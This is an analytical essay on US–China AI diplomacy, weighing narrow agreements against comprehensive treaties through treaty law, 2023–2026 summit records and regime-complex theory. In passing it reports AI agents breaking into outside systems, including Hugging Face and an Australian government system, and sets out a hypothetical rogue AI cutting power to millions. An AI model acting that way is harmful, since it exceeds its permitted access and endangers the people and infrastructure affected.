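# Narrow Coalitions or Comprehensive Treaties for US–China Cooperation on AI

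## Kinds of agreement, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China are the world's two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). American companies are ahead, though people dispute by how much, and Chinese companies publish nearly all their models openly, so anyone can download and alter them. Both governments treat AI as a contest. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China and tightened those rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

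Some of the dangers threaten both countries. Criminals could use either country's models to break into infrastructure or help build a biological weapon. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, have already hacked into outside systems during tests. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche worries that if an agent got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

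Many analysts, including Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expect the United States and China to make rules for AI through a series of narrow agreements rather than a comprehensive treaty. A narrow agreement is an understanding on a single issue, binding or not, that leaves other disputes aside. A comprehensive treaty is a binding agreement that covers many AI issues, or AI development as a whole, under one set of obligations. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Chan said that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Advocates of a comprehensive treaty think that narrower agreements will not contain the danger.

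So far the two governments have reached only narrow, nonbinding understandings on AI. But an agreement's scope does not determine whether it is binding.

### The forms an agreement can take

In international law, a treaty is roughly any written agreement between states that they intend to be legally binding, whatever its title. American constitutional law uses the word more narrowly, for an agreement that the president may ratify only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it. That vote is hard to win, so presidents make most of their binding agreements with foreign governments as executive agreements, on their own authority or on authority from an ordinary act of Congress. An executive agreement binds the United States toward the other country just as a treaty does, so a binding AI deal with China would not necessarily need 67 Senate votes. An executive agreement lacks the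 Senate's backing, though, and a later president may find it easier to drop.

Governments can also make promises without legal force, so a government that breaks one harms only its reputation. One form is the joint statement, a single text that two or more governments publish together. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued one in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks.

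A readout is weaker still, because it is one government's own account of a meeting and the other side doesn't have to approve it. Nearly everything Washington and Beijing have "agreed" about AI exists as a pair of readouts, so it is worth reading both.

A memorandum of understanding falls between a joint statement and a binding agreement. Both sides sign it, but it usually has no legal force. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would sign one on crisis communications. In November they were still working on it. Progress had been slow because officials within the US administration disagreed, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agreement to sign a document later is a separate kind of agreement, and it is common between the US and China.

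Two further terms describe what an agreement is for. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting military forces. A regular dialogue commits officials only to meet and exchange views. People who favor a US–China dialogue on AI want quite different things from it, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) compare several proposals in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, which would make the talks a negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis-management mechanism in which the two governments define red lines, for instance on cyber operations and the theft of models.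 MacCarthy and Schonander think both goals are premature. They would have technical experts share their methods for finding and reducing risks, without making either side's conduct depend on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, has called this approach "parallel".

### Scope, breadth, depth and legal force

Agreements are better described by four separate measures, although writers on AI diplomacy often use "broad", "strong" and "binding" as if the words went together. Scope is the number of issues an agreement covers. Breadth is the number of states that take part. Depth is how much the agreement changes what those states would otherwise do. Legal force is whether international law obliges them to keep it.

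Five cases, four real and one a proposal, show how freely these vary.

| Agreement | Scope | Breadth | Depth | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | One class of missiles | United States and Soviet Union | Great: they destroyed some 2,700 missiles | Binding, with a Senate vote |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Safety at sea and in the air | United States and China | Modest: regular meetings between the militaries | Binding, without a Senate vote |
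| UN General Assembly resolution on AI, March 2024 | Safety, development, human rights and more | All UN members | Slight | None |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | United States and China | Close to zero | None |
| Comprehensive AI treaty (proposed) | AI development as a whole | Both powers, probably with others | Very great, if the parties keep it | Binding |

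The missile treaty was very narrow, yet it changed the behavior of two superpowers more than most broad agreements have. The General Assembly resolution covered nearly every country and nearly every AI issue, but it imposed no obligations.

The maritime agreement, also between the United States and China, shows that legal force does not guarantee that an agreement will keep working. The two defense ministries signed this narrow agreement to lower the risk of collisions and miscalculation between their ships and aircraft. In August 2022, China suspended the meetings held under it over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The meetings resumed twenty months later, in April 2024, and have since taken place twice a year, according to UA.News' *США та Китай погодили порядок денний морських робочих груп на 2027 рік*. The latest session ran from 18 to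 20 November 2026 in Shanghai, in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Officers there reviewed the past year's encounters against agreed rules of behavior and settled the topics for 2027, according to Global Times (2026).

Depth is the hardest of the four to observe, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agreement. In 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. On their account, the statement changed almost nothing in either country's conduct. It may still have been useful as reassurance, which depth does not measure.

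The objection that an AI treaty would need the consent of 190 governments is about breadth, while the objection that it would bring in chips, tariffs and Taiwan is about scope. An argument against including many countries is not automatically an argument against covering many issues, or vice versa, because a treaty between two countries could in principle cover all of AI development and a universal treaty could cover a single practice.

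### Three meanings of "narrow coalition"

"Narrow coalition" is similarly ambiguous. Writers use it for at least three arrangements, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

"Narrow coalition" sometimes means a bilateral deal on one issue, such as the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026. Most forecasts about US–China cooperation concern this kind of deal.

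A narrow coalition can also mean a small group that includes both powers. The three-way nuclear declaration in Shenzhen takes this form. AI has no close equivalent yet. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, a general statement on the risks of frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time), but so did 26 other governments and the European Union.

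Finally, people use the phrase for a group that leaves one of the powers out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies that began work in November 2024, did not include China among its initial members. At a G7 meeting in 2026, participants suggested an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. China has partners too. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that China's foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations. Political scientists call such a group a club if its members can keep its benefits from outsiders.

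A group that excludes China or the United States does not need the excluded country's consent. Such groups form readily, but that is little evidence of whether the two rivals will agree with each other. A group that one power has built to gain an edge over the other could even make agreement between them harder.

### Official contacts from 2023 to Shenzhen

Official US–China talks on AI go back to 15 November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between their governments. The Chinese foreign ministry listed a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. The same small difference appeared again in 2026, when Chinese officials recorded an institution and American officials recorded a purpose.

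Delegations met once under that arrangement, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and published no joint statement. American officials said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, and it named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) later wrote that the two delegations had come for different conversations. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

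Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024, and this time the two governments' readouts agreed on the central point, the leaders' view that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest statement about AI that the two governments have put in writing, though each did so in its own document.

For more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, trade displaced AI on the US–China agenda. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on trade in Busan, South Korea, in late October 2025. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the revival of the AI talks to an announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public.

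Five weeks later, Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reported. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, though Trump and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Bessent's description, a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors such as terrorists and criminals, was much narrower than Guo's, which was about promoting AI's development and governance together.

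Washington and Beijing spent the summer deciding who would take part in the talks. In July, Quartz (2026) wrote that Bessent would lead the American side and that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks, citing a Reuters report based on five unnamed sources. MacCarthy and Schonander had meanwhile heard a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, one of the most senior figures in the Communist Party, which would have meant that China wanted political talks.

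Trade negotiators ended up handling the talks on AI. On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a team led by the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters to discuss trade and AI. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced four days later that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, as part of their regular consultations on economics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to keep AI safety separate from export controls. Bessent and He now lead the talks on both AI and trade, which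 at least makes it easier for either side to ask for a concession on one in return for a concession on the other.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the fullest record so far. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a China–US AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due in November. The White House described the results in similar terms, but the two governments differed on several points.

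The White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers, and it called the new body the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The two sides also counted the meetings differently. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, said that the "next round" would take place in November. The American side spoke of inaugural talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If we include Geneva, three separate meetings could be considered the first. The count matters because it determines whether a working institution already existed in September, as the Chinese count implies, or had only been promised.

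The two sides also disagree about where the talks should lead. Guo said on the Monday after the visit that the bilateral dialogue was a pathway to global governance of AI, with the United Nations at its center. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He also did not present the September results as a limit on American companies. On the day the two governments published their statements, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

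By then the two governments had agreed to the channel in principle, but neither had publicly explained what would count as an incident or who would answer at each end.

The presidents met again for about an hour on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Three different accounts of what they decided about AI are in circulation.

The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint decision, and includes nothing specific about weapons. Treasury Secretary Bessent was much more definite on American television the next day, saying that both sides had agreed that "no major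 military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Also on 20 November, Trump instead said that the two presidents were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

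The three accounts do not contradict one another, but a Chinese official could endorse every word of Xi's sentence without accepting Bessent's rule on military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included that rule, so it rests on the word of one participant. The Lima agreement is better documented because both governments wrote down the same commitment. The evidence from Shenzhen shows at most that both presidents favor human control of AI in general terms, and that the American side believes, or wants others to believe, that this extends to major military operations.

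### The dialogue due in November

The dialogue session that the two governments had promised for November was separate from the presidents' hour together at the summit. The two are easy to confuse because Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. He added that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

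The Chinese commerce ministry had instead described a dialogue led by He and Bessent, with the next session before the end of the month, in a statement carried in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. UDN, a Taiwanese daily, gave the date as 27 November in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* and reported that both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, an editor's caption in Caixin still gave November as the date of the next session. The caption appears in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should take up next.

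As of 5 December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that the two delegations met on 27 November, or that the meeting was postponed or cancelled.

The silence is weak evidence that the meeting did not happen, because China's commerce ministry does sometimes publicize working-level talks. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that a new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and that the ministry announced the results the next day. A dispute over tariffs could well have delayed the talks on AI, since the same officials are in charge of both subjects. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans for new tariffs on 25 November, with a rate of 20% for China, and that the commerce ministry replied on 26 November that China reserved the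 right to take "necessary measures". But no official has said that the dispute delayed the AI talks, and the delegations may have met without telling the press. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

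## The argument that agreement will come issue by issue

Forecasts such as Kyle Chan's rest on an argument that people seldom write out in full. It has four premises:

1. The interests of the two governments clash overall, but they overlap on some matters.
2. Washington and Beijing can handle those matters apart from their other disputes.
3. A package is only as acceptable as its worst clause, and it takes longer to negotiate than a deal on one issue.
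4. Binding form adds costs of its own, such as the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate.

If all four premises are true, we should expect small, mostly nonbinding agreements, each on a single issue. But the conclusion may change if only some of them are true. For example, if packages and treaties are hard to achieve and the two governments share no separable interests, we should expect no agreement of any kind.

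### Shared dangers and disputed remedies

Scott Bessent stated a version of the first premise the day after the Shenzhen summit. Asked how the United States could agree with China to limit military AI while trying to win the AI race, the treasury secretary replied that these were "two very different" things. America had to stay ahead in the race, he said, but keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

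Without a test for where the two countries' interests overlap, any topic could count. In *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, Bill offers readers of the China newsletter Sinocism a test with three conditions: both countries are vulnerable to the danger, neither can fully protect itself alone, and both want to prevent it even while they compete. Accidental nuclear escalation and engineered pathogens clearly meet all three. But the proposal's agenda also includes job losses, which fail the second condition because each government can deal with them at home.

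Some American analysts think the overlap isn't real. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, argues that Beijing favors arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. It expects that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to Geneva in 2024, makes a milder complaint in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), saying that the Chinese side chose not to take the risks seriously and sought geopolitical advantage. But he thinks that since then more Chinese researchers have come to worry about the risks, China's leaders have spoken about them more openly, and the country's own capable models have given it confidence.

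The Lima statement on nuclear weapons came only six months after Geneva, so a bad first meeting did not rule out a narrow understanding. Cheating is a worry only where there is something to gain by it, and a government that already wants humans to control its nuclear weapons gains little from secretly breaking a promise to keep them in control. This reply defends the premise, but it works best for agreements that change very little, because either country would again be tempted to cheat if a rule made it give up a real advantage.

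A further difficulty, which I think is more serious than cheating, is that two governments can fear the same thing and still want opposite remedies. Washington and Beijing would both like to keep powerful models away from criminals, but they are far from agreeing on whose models are the problem. In the same interview, Bessent blamed AI-enabled attacks on Chinese models and said that America's best defense was for its own companies to stay at the frontier. Chinese commentators, in turn, suspect American motives. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

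Nuclear weapons are the exception because both governments already accept the remedy, which is human control. This may be why Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear domain might offer more room for agreement than other areas of AI or nuclear policy.

### Keeping AI apart from everything else

The second premise has the worst record in practice. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Karman Lucero explains why in *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, written for Project Syndicate a few months after the meeting. Many Chinese experts saw the dangers of AI as abstract or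 distant, while the chip restrictions were already hurting Chinese companies.

A shared interest also does not protect talks from disputes over other issues. Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan interrupted the maritime meetings and, as American diplomats complain in *MAD problem*, led China to end talks on climate change. Still, Beijing agreed to the Lima statement while the chip controls remained in force, so the two countries can sometimes keep issues separate.

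### Packages, worst clauses and time

An example shows the logic of the third premise. Suppose a deal has ten clauses, each with a 90% chance of being acceptable to both governments. If those chances are independent, the whole package has only about a 35% chance of passing (0.9 to the tenth power). Negotiating each clause separately would produce nine agreements on average.

The calculation assumes that a government will reject a whole deal over one bad clause. Governments often accept a clause they dislike to get one they want, and such trades (issue linkage) are the main reason to negotiate a package. The "worst clause" argument therefore holds only for clauses that a government would refuse whatever it was offered in return. AI may have some such clauses. Chatham House, a London think tank, judges that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights,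 the numbers that make up a trained model. It adds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by international agreement when it could regulate at home. Splitting up a package would save the other clauses, but these objections would still block a narrow agreement that required such inspections.

The evidence on time comes mostly from trade. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of tariff talks:

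| Start of round | Parties | Duration | Tariff cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 19 | 8 months | 26% |
| 1986 (Uruguay round) | 125 | 91 months | 38% |

These numbers are weak evidence about a treaty between two countries. Between the rounds, the number of parties rose more than sixfold and the agenda grew to include services and intellectual property, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more countries from the effect of more issues. The Uruguay round was also faster when measured by pairs of trading partners. Nineteen countries form 171 pairs and 125 countries form 7,750, so the Uruguay round settled terms for about 85 pairs a month, compared with 21 in 1947.

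Narrow talks between two parties can be slow too. The 1991 START treaty covered only the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union, yet it took nine years to negotiate, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft is from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development. Although the draft proposes a sweeping AI treaty, its annotations make the same historical point as supporters of narrow deals, that governments built the nuclear rules through separate treaties, with one for the inspection agency, another against the spread of weapons, and others to limit arsenals.

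Within the past two years, states have agreed a UN convention against cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* fairly cites these against some people's view that today's politics rule out large agreements altogether. They show that large numbers of states can still reach agreement, but because each deals with a single subject, they are little evidence of how many subjects one agreement could cover.

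### Binding form and the Senate

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms control negotiators for "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty" (2026). The forecast assumes that current conditions continue. On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it.

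The party split in the Senate would make a treaty hard to approve. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 seats after the November 2026 midterm elections, so even if they were united they would need eleven Republicans to reach the 67 votes a treaty requires. Wiblin thinks an ordinary AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, but expects 67 to be much harder. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led the push to act: Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn.

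But Wiblin is writing about overriding a presidential veto, which also takes two-thirds. A treaty with China would reach the Senate only if the president had negotiated and wanted it, and a Republican president's support would presumably bring some Republican votes. The bigger obstacle is persuading a president to negotiate such a treaty at all.

The Senate also affects how treaties are drafted. When governments negotiated the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015, they expected the Senate to reject a strong treaty. So, as Cihon and his co-authors recount, they settled on a system in which countries make pledges and review them, with few legal obligations. This allowed the American president to join without a Senate vote. The United States later withdrew anyway, leaving every other party with the weaker text.

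An executive agreement would avoid the vote, but it would not give the president new powers over American companies. Lucero doubts the government has much authority to regulate private uses of AI, and notes that recent Supreme Court decisions support treating some code as protected speech. A deal that limited what companies may build would probably need an act of Congress.

None of this favors narrow agreements as such, because a treaty on one issue needs the same 67 votes as a treaty on ten. If anything, the requirement favors the package, since the president has to win the vote once instead of ten times. Nuclear arms control supports the same conclusion. Perry World House considers a return to the treaty-based approach of the superpower era unlikely to work now that there are three nuclear "peers". It also notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired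 in February 2026 without a successor. New START was itself a narrow treaty, so its end is a reason to expect fewer binding commitments of any scope.

### Climate change and the theory of regime complexes

The best-developed theory of why governments end up with many small agreements comes from work on climate change. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) asked why two decades of work on a single strong system had produced many separate institutions. They call the result a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions and agreements on one subject, with none in charge of the rest. They argue that a comprehensive regime appears when nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a broad subject. When their interests diverge, those states may prefer a regime complex to any single institution they could realistically get.

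They explain the climate case in three ways. The first is functional, which is that "climate change" is several problems with different structures. Every country benefits from lower emissions, including those that do nothing, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Poorer countries may want payment before they join. Reflecting sunlight away from Earth raises the opposite difficulty, because one country might do it alone and the others might need to stop it. A single institution would struggle to handle all of these problems.

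Their strategic explanation is that once states with similar interests have formed a club, they see little reason to make the concessions that a universal system would demand. The leading states still want some links between issues, which keeps the system from breaking up entirely. The organizational explanation is that governments that act early build institutions to suit themselves and resist rebuilding them later, as the European Union did after designing its own policies around the Kyoto Protocol's targets and emissions trading.

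The 1997 Kyoto Protocol was supposed to grow into the comprehensive system, but it placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Keohane and Victor cite studies that found the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, had done much more to reduce warming gases than Kyoto had. In 2009 the G20 countries made little headway on regulating emissions in general but agreed to cut fossil fuel subsidies.

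Besides explaining and predicting regime complexes, Keohane and Victor recommend them, arguing that they are more flexible across issues and adapt better over time. Kazakhstan, for example, spent over a decade trying to join the group of countries with binding Kyoto targets so that it could trade emissions. The rules kept it out, but a looser system might have let it in.

They concede that a comprehensive regime would probably be superior if it could be legitimate, adaptive and effective. But they argue that a real regime complex should be compared with a comprehensive regime that governments might actually create, which they think would look a lot like Kyoto. They also don't think that just any collection of small agreements will do, and they list six criteria: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy, political sustainability and "epistemic quality", which includes how well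 the rules fit the science. Determinacy means that the parties can readily tell what a rule requires. The US–China channel for AI incidents does not currently meet this criterion, because neither government has publicly defined an incident.

In one respect, cooperation should be easier on AI than on climate, because AI has only two leading powers. Keohane and Victor observe that cooperation works better when a few identifiable players can watch one another and retaliate, as under the treaty that protected fur seals in the North Pacific.

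The comparison with climate also makes small agreements look more effective than they may be for AI. Every ton of carbon that a country doesn't emit helps a little, so a patchwork covering half the world's emissions achieves roughly half of what a complete system would. Some AI dangers are different. If one uncontrolled system could do catastrophic damage anywhere, the danger is more like the sunlight problem, where a single actor is enough. An agreement that misses that actor may achieve very little. Partial cooperation is still useful against misuse by criminals or accidents between militaries. The case for a regime complex for AI therefore depends a good deal on which danger it is meant to address.

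The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the theory to AI two months before the Geneva talks. It lists four functions for a future regime complex: building scientific understanding, setting standards, spreading the benefits, and protecting collective security. It gives three reasons to divide the work. Governments must make progress on all four at once. They can choose different partners for different issues. And they can begin without treaties, which the paper expects to be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term.

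The same paper acknowledges that, with nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and governments become harder to hold to account. Rivals can also abandon a body they dislike and set up a competing one, which Carnegie considers particularly common between adversaries such as the United States and China. Narrow agreements look most realistic for these two countries, but they are therefore also the pair most likely to suffer from the fragmentation such agreements bring.

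### Breadth against depth

Cihon and colleagues are often useful to supporters of small agreements, but they take no firm side. They ask how far AI governance should be centralized, meaning placed under a single global institution, and they find real advantages in centralization. A strong central body has influence well beyond its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of a conflict with the World Trade Organization. A single institution also saves money and travel, which matters most to poorer states and to civil society groups that can't attend a dozen forums.

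Separate bodies can also work against each other. Cihon, Maas and Kemp give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which Keohane and Victor credit with doing more for the climate than Kyoto. From 1987 the treaty encouraged replacing chemicals that damage the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to agree on a correction.

Their case against centralization is that large institutions are slow to create and brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails publicly, it may discredit better proposals. They fear that locking in a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

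Their other objection is the trade-off between breadth and depth, which makes it hard for an agreement to have both many members and demanding rules. Strict rules keep reluctant states out, so negotiators who want everyone to join have to soften them, as they did in Paris.

This trade-off hardly arises for a treaty between the United States and China alone. It would matter if the two powers needed other countries to join, for instance to stop developers from moving their work abroad. Cihon, Maas and Kemp also discuss scope, describing a proposal to split military AI into separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify at least some of them. This argument for dividing the subject depends on the claim about worst clauses and needs the same qualifications.

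### Expecting narrow deals and wanting them

Whether the US and China will make narrow deals is a separate question from whether they should. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* says that "surgical collaboration won't be enough" to stay safe as AI advances, but someone could agree and still expect only narrow deals. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, told readers before the September 2026 talks not to expect a treaty, and in the same passage urged the two governments to discuss humans losing control of advanced models. Forecasts that a treaty is impossible can also make one less likely, if they lead officials to stop preparing for it.

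The issue-by-issue view has been a reasonably good forecast. Shortly before Xi's September visit, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai thought concrete joint steps were unlikely and doubted that the two sides would get beyond a statement of principles, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The presidents then agreed to set up the incident channel and the dialogue, which was somewhat more than Jiang expected but still narrow and nonbinding.

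The people who recommend small steps disagree about what the steps are for. Lucero wants "multiple, targeted bargains", each aimed at a specific problem in a particular use of AI. Lucero thinks the governments' aims are too far apart for a broader agreement, but that they can trade where they need the same thing. Lucero's model is US–China cooperation on fentanyl. Biden raised the Chinese factories with Xi, the leaders reached a political agreement, and then unofficial talks and cooperation between law enforcement agencies began to produce results. For AI, Lucero expects unofficial experts to do most of the preparatory work, because an agreement on autonomous weapons, for example, would require each side to understand how the other's military would carry it out.

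Xiao identifies distrust as the central problem in *Beyond the AI Race*, a contribution from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao proposes technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI failures, talks to settle terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. These are valuable partly because experts who meet regularly become familiar with one another, which over time should restore enough trust to manage the risks.

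Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to problems inside the two governments. It describes an "expertise-authority gap," in which the officials who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the ones who can make decisions about them. The American testing center, CAISI, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and has no power over releases. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. The paper therefore expects a layered arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years, with technical channels, political oversight and a few confidence-building measures. These would begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, and in the best case might extend to loss of control.

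This diagnosis challenges the assumption that narrow agreements are easy. If neither government has an office that can both understand an AI model and commit the state, even a small agreement may never be carried out. The Asia Society's example is the Geneva channel, which had the backing of both presidents but did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

MacCarthy and Schonander ask for less than any of these. The exchange of methods they propose would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. They rule out even shared norms as a goal for now, though red lines might follow once some trust exists. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* takes a similar position and warns negotiators against binding commitments and verifiable metrics "at all costs". It values the Cold War hotline only for keeping adversaries in contact during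 crises.

The main question is whether one side's step should depend on the other's. Keohane and Victor think that small steps work because each is conditional on what the partner did last, as in trade talks and arms control. MacCarthy and Schonander would remove that condition. Their version is more likely to survive a breach, since a breach by one side gives the other no reason to stop. But it also gives neither side a reason to do anything it wouldn't have done alone, so it is hard to see how it could produce deep cooperation.

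### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House doubts that any of these gradual routes will lead to lasting rules. It expects a substantive system of governance to emerge, if at all, in response to a crisis that makes doing nothing clearly worse than coordinating. Jiang similarly said in September that concrete steps "might also need some accident or crisis".

The Harris brothers describe a sequence of events they call an "AI Chernobyl". In Jeremie Harris's example, a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die. Trump and Xi then negotiate directly, and each has to be sure that the other will stop. Jeremie Harris adds that the technology to verify that China had stopped does not yet exist. The brothers conclude that the United States should prepare its means of enforcement before it needs them.

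The usual precedent for the idea that fear produces agreement is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It led to narrow agreements: a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and an August 1963 treaty that banned some nuclear tests but not underground ones. The crisis therefore gives much less support to the hope that fear will produce a comprehensive agreement. A writer whom The Wire China interviewed in 2026 had heard from friends in the Biden administration that China has "no muscle memory" of the crisis and so takes arms control less seriously. But on a trip to four Chinese cities, the writer found that people raised AI safety unprompted.

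One problem with the crisis thesis is that it is hard to test. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face and an Australian government system, and Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed Washington and Beijing without killing anyone. The two governments responded by reviving their talks and agreeing on a channel. This could support the thesis, because a scare led them to act, or count against it, because no deaths were necessary, and supporters can always say that the next incident will have to be worse.

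A disaster would not necessarily bring the two governments together, either. Xiao points out that an AI failure may be hard to tell from a deliberate attack, and that officials may have very little time to work out which it was. If a power grid failed in one country and its leaders suspected the other, the crisis could start a conflict before the two governments reached any agreement.

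## Separate deals or one package

A crisis or a change in terms can make two governments accept a deal they had refused. Since the 1970s, scholars have studied issue linkage, in which agreement on one matter depends on concessions in another.

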